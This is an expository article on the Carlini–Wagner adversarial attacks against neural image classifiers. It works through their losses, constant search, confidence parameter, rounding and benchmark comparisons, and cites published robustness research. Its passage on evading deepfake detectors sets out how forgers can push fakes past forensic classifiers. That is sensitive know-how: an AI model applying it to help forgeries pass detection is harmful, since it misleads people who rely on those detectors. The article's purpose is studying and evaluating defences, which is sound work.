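# The Carlini–Wagner attacks and the evaluation of neural classifiers, from adversarial-example detectors to deepfake detectors

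## Classifiers, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. An altered photograph can look unchanged to a person and still receive a different label from a neural network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and researchers have been proposing defences ever since. Telling whether a defence works has been harder. Carlini and Wagner (2016), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, changed how the field tests defences with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attacks search for the smallest change that alters a network's label, and succeeded on networks that earlier methods had failed to fool. Researchers now use the same style of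 testing on forensic classifiers, which judge whether an image, video or recording is real or synthetic. People trying to evade these classifiers have an obvious motive to tamper with the input.

### From pixels to a label

A neural image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, x. A grey picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). The grey handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The layers produce one raw score per class, called a logit, and the full list of logits is written Z(x). The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each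 result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers serve as the class probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest.

A classifier choosing among cat, dog and fox might give an image logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, 11.21, gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is cat. If a small change to the pixels moves the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.46 and 0.11, and the label changes to dog. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them.

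Most attacks follow a gradient, the list of rates at which some output changes as each pixel changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and an attacker can compute them for the pixels instead. It matters which output the attacker follows. With logits of 20, 10 and 1, the cat probability is about 0.99995, and a small change to a pixel hardly affects it, even though the logits may change substantially.

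### Adversarial examples and distance

The perturbation δ is the change added to the original input x, so the altered image is x + δ. An untargeted adversarial example can receive any wrong label, while a targeted one is harder to produce because it must receive the particular wrong label t that the attacker chose. Running a targeted attack once for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x yields an untargeted attack. Because some targets are easier to reach than others, Carlini and Wagner report the best and worst cases over all wrong classes, and an average case in which they choose the target at random.

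Three distances are commonly used to measure how much an adversarial example differs from the original image. L0 distance counts the pixels changed. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The three can give very different values for the same change. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of only 0.1. None matches human perception exactly. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was best and built an attack for each.

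Accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of robustness to attack. In a test by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, heavy random noise left accuracy at 51%, while far smaller adversarial perturbations reduced it to 0%. A network can therefore tolerate random noise well and still have an adversarial example very close to almost every input.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the robustness of a classifier at an input x as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label of x. A deep network is too irregular a function for this length to be computed directly, and a search may stop at a perturbation that is short but not the shortest.

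A successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robustness at a particular input. If the attack finds an adversarial example at L2 distance 2.0, the nearest one lies at distance 2.0 or less. A better attack may lower the bound to 0.3. An attack that searches out to distance 5 and finds nothing does not establish a lower bound, because the nearest adversarial example could still be at 0.3. The other common measure, accuracy under perturbations of a fixed size, has the same limitation. A network that keeps 60% accuracy under attack has a true worst-case accuracy of at most 60%.

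A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within some distance, including those no attack has tried. Szegedy and colleagues sketched one method, which calculates how fast each layer's output can change. If the combined limit is small enough, no adversarial example can exist nearby, but a large limit does not show that one exists. Carlini and Wagner considered proof the sound approach but much harder than testing with attacks, and noted that every previous attempt had needed approximations. Most claims of robustness have therefore been based on failed attacks.

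Work on malware gave an early warning about such claims. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes one of the first attacks to evade trained classifiers by following gradients. The attack lowered a classifier's "malicious" score step by step, and whenever the altered sample went beyond a set distance from the original, it was moved back to that limit. The main test used PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file, so the attack only added them. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear classifier almost every time.

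Neural networks only seemed far more robust to the same attack. The network's score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps or never started. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack's objective that pulled each sample towards known legitimate files. This moved the search across the flat region, and the attack evaded the same networks much more often.

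### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute any gradient, while a black-box attacker has no such access. There are many levels of knowledge in between, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked several of them in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attacker with the most knowledge has both the training data and the network. One with less can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and the one with the least can only collect examples of inputs with their outputs.

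Black-box attacks are possible largely because of transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses full access to it to create adversarial examples, and submits them to the real target. Biggio and colleagues had already done this with substitutes trained on just 100 files, and their attacks evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge of it.

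An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Access to the model does not by itself make an attack adaptive, because someone with every parameter of a classifier may still run a stock attack that ignores the filter in front of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) makes this distinction explicit for adversarial-example detectors, which try to flag altered inputs. It describes three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector, and is the easiest of the three to defend against. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to get past the classifier and detector together.

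### The attacks that came first

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. As Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attack minimises c·‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t) while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation, and the loss is typically cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class t. The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size counts relative to the loss. If c is too large, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries a range of values and keeps the smallest perturbation that succeeds. It is usually called L-BFGS, after the optimisation algorithm it uses. It finds short perturbations but is slow, taking more than 50 seconds per image on one network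 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y once and then shift every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y))

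They expected such a crude step to work because they believed networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this step moves the output by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, that is about 4 for an MNIST digit and about 750 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in either. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against the linearity explanation. It found that networks were markedly more non-linear along the attack's direction than along a random one.

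After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network partly on adversarial examples, its error rate under the fast gradient sign attack fell to 17.9%. Examples made for the original network and transferred to the new one caused a 19.6% error rate. An attacker with full access to the new network could have used those examples too, so testing with only the direct attack slightly understated the network's vulnerability.

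An attack can improve on a single large step by taking many small ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, recompute the gradient after each step and clip the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps when ε was 16. They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The single-step attack halved accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, but larger values barely reduced it further until ε reached 32. The iterated attacks fooled the network more often, with finer perturbations. They point out that none of these methods guarantees a misclassification.

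Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the iterated method as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss step by step and projects the image back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. They also repeated the search from many random points inside the region. When they ran 100,000 starts each for individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is the best available argument for treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness, though the support for it is only experimental. Mądry and colleagues allow that isolated points with much higher loss may exist, and their experiments covered networks whose gradients were useful for finding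 adversarial examples.

The standard attack for L0 distance was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues. It calculates how each pixel affects the score of every class, changes the pair of pixels that does most to raise the target class and lower the others, and repeats. Using pairs lets it find changes that it would miss by considering pixels one at a time. For example, brightening one pixel might raise the target by 5 and the other classes by 0.1, while brightening a second might lower the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack stops when the label changes or when it reaches its limit on changed pixels. On MNIST it reached the chosen target 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, around 32 out of 784. Because the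 selection is greedy, a smaller set of pixels might have been enough.

DeepFool, the attack from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is untargeted and aims at L2 distance. If a two-class classifier is linear, with score f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary between the classes is a flat plane and the shortest way across has an exact formula, δ = −f(x)·w/‖w‖². With w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, that gives δ = (−1.2, −1.6), a step of length 2. A network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear function around the current point, steps to the resulting plane and repeats until the label changes. It has no guarantee of finding the shortest perturbation either. But it came closer than its predecessors, as these average perturbation lengths, each divided by the length of the image, make plain:

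| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not measured | 0.047 |

Tested with fast gradient sign alone, LeNet would have appeared five times as robust as it did under DeepFool, and GoogLeNet about 25 times as robust. The comparison somewhat disadvantages fast gradient sign, which limits L∞ distance but is measured here by L2 distance. Even so, every figure in the table is an upper bound on robustness, and it is impossible to tell from a figure alone how loose the bound is.

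### Forensic classifiers and their error rates

A forensic classifier labels an image as either real or synthetic, so it needs only a single score. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) denotes this score f(x), which is higher the more likely the image x is to be synthetic. The classifier labels the image real when f(x) is below a threshold τ, so a forger wants a small perturbation δ that brings f(x + δ) below τ.

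The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that it wrongly flags. Raising τ lowers both. Carlini and Farid fix the false positive rate at 5% for some of their tests and call that high, given how rare synthetic images were overall. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 uploaded photographs are fake and the classifier catches 90 of them, it also flags 495 real photographs, so about five in six of its alarms are false. A higher threshold would flag fewer real photographs, but a forger could then evade detection with a smaller change to a fake.

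To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible τ and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For example, if two fake images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real images score 0.7 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

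An attacker can push the AUC below 0.5, the value expected from guessing. If the attacker alters the two fakes until they score 0.3 and 0.1, while the real images still score 0.7 and 0.2, a fake outscores a real image in only one of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.25. At an AUC below 0.5, the classifier ranks fakes as more real than real images more often than not. Carlini and Farid reduced one classifier's AUC to 0.0005, meaning that an altered fake scored as more synthetic than a real photograph in about one pair out of 2,000. Reversing the classifier's verdicts would not fix it, because unaltered fakes would then pass as real.

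## How the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack works

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack searches for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 distance, that makes a network give an image x a chosen wrong label t. The earlier L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues had the same aim and also minimised a distance plus a loss. Carlini and Wagner redesigned it by comparing seven losses, three ways of keeping pixels in their valid range and three optimisers, and found that the choice of loss mattered most.

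### From a constraint to a loss

Written out in full, the problem is to

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is a distance, C(x + δ) is the label that the network gives the altered image, and n is the number of pixel values. The condition on the label is the awkward part. A label stays the same over a whole region and then jumps to another at a boundary, so it has no gradient to show which way the boundary lies.

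Carlini and Wagner replace the label with a loss f that changes gradually and is zero or negative exactly when the network chooses t. The condition then reads f(x + δ) ≤ 0. Next they drop it as a condition and add the loss to the quantity that the attack minimises:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)
subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The distance term keeps the image close to the original, the loss term moves it towards the target class, and the positive constant c sets the balance. Here c multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS attack the constant multiplied the distance, so a c that is too small now leaves the label unchanged. Carlini and Wagner note that for a suitable c the new problem has the same solution as the old one. The L2 attack uses the squared L2 distance for D, which has a simpler gradient and does not change which perturbation is shortest.

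Many losses could serve as f. In a talk on the attack, Carlini and Wagner illustrated the idea with 1 − F(x′)ₜ, where x′ is the altered image and F(x′)ₜ is the probability that the network gives to class t. That loss is easy to grasp, but losses built on probabilities mostly work badly. The attack itself uses logits:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit among all classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives a margin that is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target has the highest logit of all. The logits of the remaining classes do not affect the margin, so the attack does not use any of its perturbation to lower them.

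The outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below −κ, where κ is the confidence parameter. The loss reaches this minimum once the target class's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ. Its gradient is then zero, so only the distance term still changes the image, moving it back towards the original. Carlini and Wagner normally set κ to 0, which requires only that the label change.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the target is dog. Cat has the highest non-target logit, so the loss is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If the attack changes the logits to 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1, the difference becomes 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. With κ = 0, the loss is then at its minimum of 0, but with κ = 1 it is −0.1 and can still fall to −1, so the attack keeps increasing the gap between dog's logit and the highest other logit.

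### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

An ordinary gradient step can push a pixel's value below 0 or above 1, which is not a valid brightness. Earlier work used the L-BFGS-B algorithm, which enforces these limits itself. Carlini and Wagner wanted to be able to use other optimisers, so they compared three ways of enforcing the limits.

Projection takes a normal step and then clips every pixel back into the valid range. This can go wrong with an optimiser that has momentum, meaning that each step depends partly on earlier ones. Clipping changes the image but not the optimiser's record of its earlier steps.

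A second method lets pixel values leave the range [0, 1] and clips them only when computing the loss, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). A pixel then enters the network as 1 whether its value is 1.29 or 1.3, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel is zero. Even if darkening the pixel well below 1 would help, the gradient doesn't indicate this.

The attack uses the third method, a change of variables. It gives each pixel a new variable wᵢ and sets

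xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is, and the optimiser can adjust w without limits. For example, a pixel of 0.6 corresponds to w = 0.203, and darkening it to 0.384 means moving w to −0.236. The slope is never zero, although it becomes very small near black and white. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) first shrinks the image's range by about one part in two million.

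With the limits removed, Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam needed far fewer steps. Adam keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale the steps, so a variable with a consistently small gradient still moves at a reasonable pace. They ran Adam for 10,000 iterations, although in 92% of cases it came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000.

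### Seven losses compared

The main experiment tested every combination of the seven losses and the three ways of limiting pixel values on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, the attack tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 Adam iterations per value. The table gives the mean L2 distance on MNIST with a randomly chosen target class, followed by the attack's success rate. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. Two of the losses use softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is a smooth version of max(z, 0).

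| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2: rival's probability minus target's, floor at 0 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: softplus of the same difference | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: 0.5 minus target's probability, floor at 0 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
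| f5: minus the logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6: rival's logit minus target's, floor at 0 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7: softplus of the logit difference | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The smallest mean distance in the table, 3.22 for f2, is misleading. Each mean covers only the attacks that succeeded, so the means can't be compared without also looking at the success rates. f2 failed on more than half of the instances, presumably the harder ones. When Carlini and Wagner kept only the hardest target class for each image, the success rate of f2 fell to 18% and its mean distance also fell, to 2.93. The mean for f6 rose to 6.03, as expected for a harder task, and f6 still succeeded every time.

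The logit difference f6, which is the attack's loss with κ = 0, gave the shortest distances of the four losses that never failed. The method of keeping pixels within their limits mattered much less than the choice of loss. Clipping inside the loss lengthened the perturbations for f6 by about 18%, while projection did slightly better than the tanh change of variables, both for f6 and on the hardest targets (5.89 against 6.03). The change of variables is therefore a convenience and not the source of the attack's strength.

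Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objective functions and remark that earlier papers had recommended it most often. Their table only partly supports that ranking. Cross-entropy produced perturbations 25% to 29% longer than f6's when both used the change of variables, but it never failed, whereas f2, f3 and f4 failed often.

### Why probabilities are a poor guide

To find out why some losses did so badly, Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to an adversarial example made from it, and recorded the target class's logit along the line. The logit rose almost linearly with distance, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turns this steady rise into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability stays close to zero for most of the line and then rises sharply near the decision boundary.

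With two classes, if the target's logit is 14 below the other class's, the target's probability is about 0.0000008. Raising the target's logit by one adds only 0.0000014. The same increase from half a logit below to half a logit above raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.62. A loss such as f4 therefore hardly responds to early progress, even though the logits change as fast at the start as at the end.

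No single value of c can cope with such a loss. Suppose that the attack takes a small step of length ε away from the original image. The step adds ε to the distance, and reduces the weighted loss by about c times the gradient times ε. It pays only if c is larger than 1 divided by the gradient. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image, so c has to be about a million before the search will move at all. (With squared distance the first tiny movement costs almost nothing, but the search stalls immediately afterwards for the same reason.)

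At the closest adversarial example, the average gradient was 2⁻¹, and a c of just over 2 would have been enough. A c of a million now makes the loss term outweigh the distance term by about half a million to one, so gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, almost regardless of how far that takes the image from the original. A lower c would balance the two terms near the boundary but would leave the search stuck at the start. When Carlini and Wagner allowed constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f4 needed a c of 10⁶ on average.

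A loss on logits avoids the problem because its gradient stays roughly the same along the whole path, so a single value of c can balance the loss against the distance.

Taking the logarithm of the probability has much the same benefit. When the target class trails by 14 logits, closing the gap by one logit lowers the negative log of its probability by almost exactly 1. At the boundary, the slope is one half. The gradient therefore varies by a factor of two, compared with about 300,000 for f4, which explains how f5 came so close to f6 even though it is computed from a probability.

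It also makes the result for cross-entropy puzzling. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the target's probability, so f1 and f5 should differ by at most a constant and perform alike. The formulas printed in the paper do not resolve this, because f1 has the wrong sign and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that can never be positive. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is convincing for f2, f3 and f4, but less so for cross-entropy.

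### Finding c, with two pixels

A two-pixel image and a linear classifier with two classes can illustrate the role of c. If the margin of the source class over the target is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the image is (0.6, 0.5), the margin starts at 1.8 + 2 − 2 = 1.8. The attack has to reduce it to 0.

DeepFool's formula for linear classifiers gives the shortest perturbation a length of 1.8/5 = 0.36, because the margin of 1.8 falls by 5 per unit of distance. This perturbation changes the pixels by −0.216 and −0.288 and gives the image (0.384, 0.212), where the margin is exactly 0.

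With κ = 0, the attack minimises the squared distance plus c times the margin, counting the margin only while it is positive. After moving a distance s in the best direction, the total is

s² + c · max(1.8 − 5s, 0)

While the margin is positive, the slope of this expression is 2s − 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. If c is below 0.144, that point comes before the boundary at 0.36, and the attack stops there and fails. If c is above 0.144, the total keeps falling until the boundary. Beyond the boundary the loss is 0, so the total is just the squared distance, which increases with s. The minimum is therefore at the boundary, at distance 0.36, for every c above 0.144.

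The attacker does not know the figure 0.144 and has to search for it. A binary search starts with an interval, tries the middle, and keeps the lower half after a success and the upper half after a failure. Starting from 0 to 1, it goes like this:

| c | Distance moved | Margin left | Result | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0 | success | 0 to 0.25 |
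| 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.2375 | failure | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | 0.36 | 0 | success | 0.125 to 0.1875 |

Strictly speaking, a margin of exactly 0 is a tie between two classes. In practice, gradient descent moves back and forth across the decision boundary, and the attack keeps the closest image to the original that crossed it.

In this example every successful c leads to the same perturbation. Real networks are not linear, and for them the smallest successful c is usually a good choice. A larger c can make the first steps too greedy and carry the image towards a part of the boundary that is further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner ran f6 on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with longer perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best c's result 70% of the time, and within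 30% of it 98% of the time.

Carlini's published program starts the search at c = 0.001 without assuming an upper limit. It multiplies c by ten after each failure until an attack succeeds, and only then starts halving the interval. By default it makes nine attempts. On the two-pixel problem these would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 (all failures), 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.15625 (all successes) and 0.128125 (a failure). Each attempt runs Adam for 10,000 iterations from the unaltered image, and the program checks the image after every iteration. It returns the closest successful image out of all 90,000, which need not come from the last value of c or from the end of a run.

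The program requires the network's logits, so Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, tells users to supply a model without the softmax. The program can also run an untargeted attack, which instead pushes the correct class's logit below the highest logit among the other classes.

### What κ costs

Setting κ to 1 in the two-pixel example means that the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 1. The margin must fall by 2.8, from 1.8 to −1, so the distance rises from 0.36 to 2.8/5 = 0.56. The new image is (0.264, 0.052).

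The threshold for c also rises, from 0.144 to 0.224. With c = 0.1875, which was enough before, the attack now stops at a distance of 0.47 with a margin of −0.54. The label has changed, but the target's lead is too small, so the program counts this as a failure and tries a larger c.

The limits on pixel values can also block the straight path. For κ = 2, that path would need a second pixel of −0.108, below the minimum of 0. The only valid image with a margin of −2 is the completely black one, (0, 0), at a distance of 0.78, and no valid image satisfies a κ above 2. Real networks have many more pixels and so much more room for changes, but a larger κ still produces a more decisive misclassification and requires a longer perturbation. A high κ is useful to an attacker because the resulting adversarial examples are more likely to fool other models too.

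For measuring robustness, κ should be 0, since any higher value finds perturbations that are longer than a change of label requires.

### Random restarts and rounding

Gradient descent only moves downhill from its current position. Suppose only one pixel matters and it starts at 0.5. Brightening it lowers the margin steadily until the label changes at 0.9. Darkening it first raises the margin slightly, to a peak at 0.42, then lowers it until the label changes at 0.3. The nearest adversarial example is therefore 0.2 away, on the dark side. But gradient descent brightens the pixel, because that lowers the margin from 0.5, so the attack settles at 0.9 and reports a distance of 0.4. This is a local minimum, a point from which every small step gives a worse result even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

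Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by starting the search from several random points around the original image. They draw the points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, since nothing outside the ball could be closer. In the one-pixel case, the ball runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Two in five starting points would fall below the peak at 0.42, and gradient descent can reach the better solution from those points.

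The last step converts the image to pixel values that an ordinary image file can store. The optimiser treats brightness as a continuous number, but these files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Earlier work mostly ignored this difference, which rarely matters for a fast gradient sign attack that shifts every pixel by 0.1 of the full brightness range. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations can be so small that rounding cancels the misclassification. The attack therefore rounds each pixel to the nearest of the 256 levels and, if this makes the result worse, tries changing one pixel at a time to a neighbouring level. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and their success rates refer to images after rounding.

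Rounding can make an attack fail, as the two-pixel result shows. On the scale from 0 to 255, (0.384, 0.212) is (97.92, 54.06), which rounds to (98, 54). The margin there is (3 · 98 + 4 · 54)/255 − 2 = 0, so the target only ties with the source class. Lowering the first pixel to 97 brings the margin to −0.012, so the target wins, and increases the distance only from 0.360 to 0.362.

Carlini's *l2_attack.py* always starts from the original image and returns unrounded values, so running it unmodified performs a slightly different attack from the one in the paper.

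### How close it comes to the shortest perturbation

All this searching makes the attack slow. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls it the state of the art for small L2 perturbations but too slow for adversarial training, where a network is trained on new adversarial examples generated against it at every step. The paper proposes a faster attack, DDN, which removes c and adjusts the length of the perturbation directly. The Carlini–Wagner attack is still a common benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) presents it as a stronger test than the fast gradient sign method, but one that requires more computation.

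Its strength depends on the software, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found when they compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They allowed each one 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For every image they took the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found, and then scored each implementation by how nearly it matched these best results, with 100 as a perfect match. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best L2 attacks scored 98.9. Five libraries' versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack did as follows:

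| Library | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 999 | 999 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 780 | 780 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ART | 84.8 | 475 | 1,524 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 201 | 201 |

Some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough, and the ART figures are consistent with this. The TorchAttacks version used only a fifth of its allowance. On a network trained to resist attacks, the five scores ranged from 44.8 to 95.2. A defense reported to survive "the Carlini–Wagner attack" may therefore have been tested against a much weaker version of it.

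Cinà and colleagues had to fit the attack's whole search into 2,000 passes, which was a handicap because most versions normally run for 10,000 steps at each value of c. Even so, newer attacks get closer to the best known result with the same number of passes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises the benchmark, lists DDN among a handful of attacks that consistently outperformed the others, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack.

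Scores like these only compare attacks with one another, and the attacks could all miss the same nearby adversarial example. Ruling that out requires the true minimum distance, which Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed for a very small network in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Their tool, Reluplex, takes a network, an image and a distance, and either produces an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They started from the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and used Reluplex in a binary search to find the minimum to within 0.001. Because such proofs are extremely slow, the network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, but it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly.

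The test used ten digits and all nine wrong labels for each, which made 90 targeted attacks per setting. The L2 attack was adapted to two other distances, L∞ and L1 (the sum of all the pixel changes). For L∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases within the time limit. In those cases, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 and the true minima 0.038, an average improvement of 11.6% per case. For L∞ on a second network, trained on adversarial examples, 81 cases finished and the improvement was again 11.6%. For L1 on that network, 64 cases finished and the improvement was 6.3%. For L1 on the first network, only six cases finished, too few to draw any conclusion.

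The attack came close to the true minimum on average, but many true minima were 30% or 40% below what it had found. Carlini and colleagues traced the gap to local minima. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. When they first moved the image a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much, because an image has hundreds of pixel values or more and a random step will seldom point in the right direction. This casts doubt on how much random restarts achieve.

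These proofs concern tiny networks and distances other than L2, so they cannot measure the L2 attack's error against a modern classifier. They do confirm that the distance it reports is only an upper bound on the shortest one, even when every setting is right. Trying more target classes does not reliably fix this, because when the attack did poorly on an image for one target, it often did poorly for many others. For one handwritten 9 on the network trained with adversarial examples, the true L∞ minima were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's results.

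## The L0 and L∞ attacks, and how all three compared with earlier ones

Gradient descent works well with L2 distance because a small change to any pixel changes the distance slightly, and the gradient measures by how much. L0 distance, by contrast, rises by 1 as soon as a pixel changes and rises no further however much that pixel changes, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. L∞ distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Carlini and Wagner therefore built the L0 and L∞ attacks as loops that solve a series of easier problems, using the same loss on logits as the L2 attack.

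### The L0 attack

There are about 10³³ ways to choose 16 pixels from the 784 in an MNIST digit, so trying them all is impractical. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that minimising L0 distance is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack works by elimination. At first every pixel is free to change, and the attack then repeats these steps:

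1. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels only. If it finds no adversarial example, stop and keep the previous one.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change δᵢ by gᵢ, the gradient of the loss f with respect to that pixel at the adversarial example.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest product to its original value, freeze it there for good, and go back to step 1.

The product estimates how much each pixel contributed to the fall in f. If one pixel changed by 0.10 and f falls by 2 per unit of change in that pixel, it contributed about 0.2. If another changed by 0.05 and f falls by 10 per unit, it contributed about 0.5. The attack freezes the first pixel because it contributed less, even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the L0 distance was 1.5 times as high.

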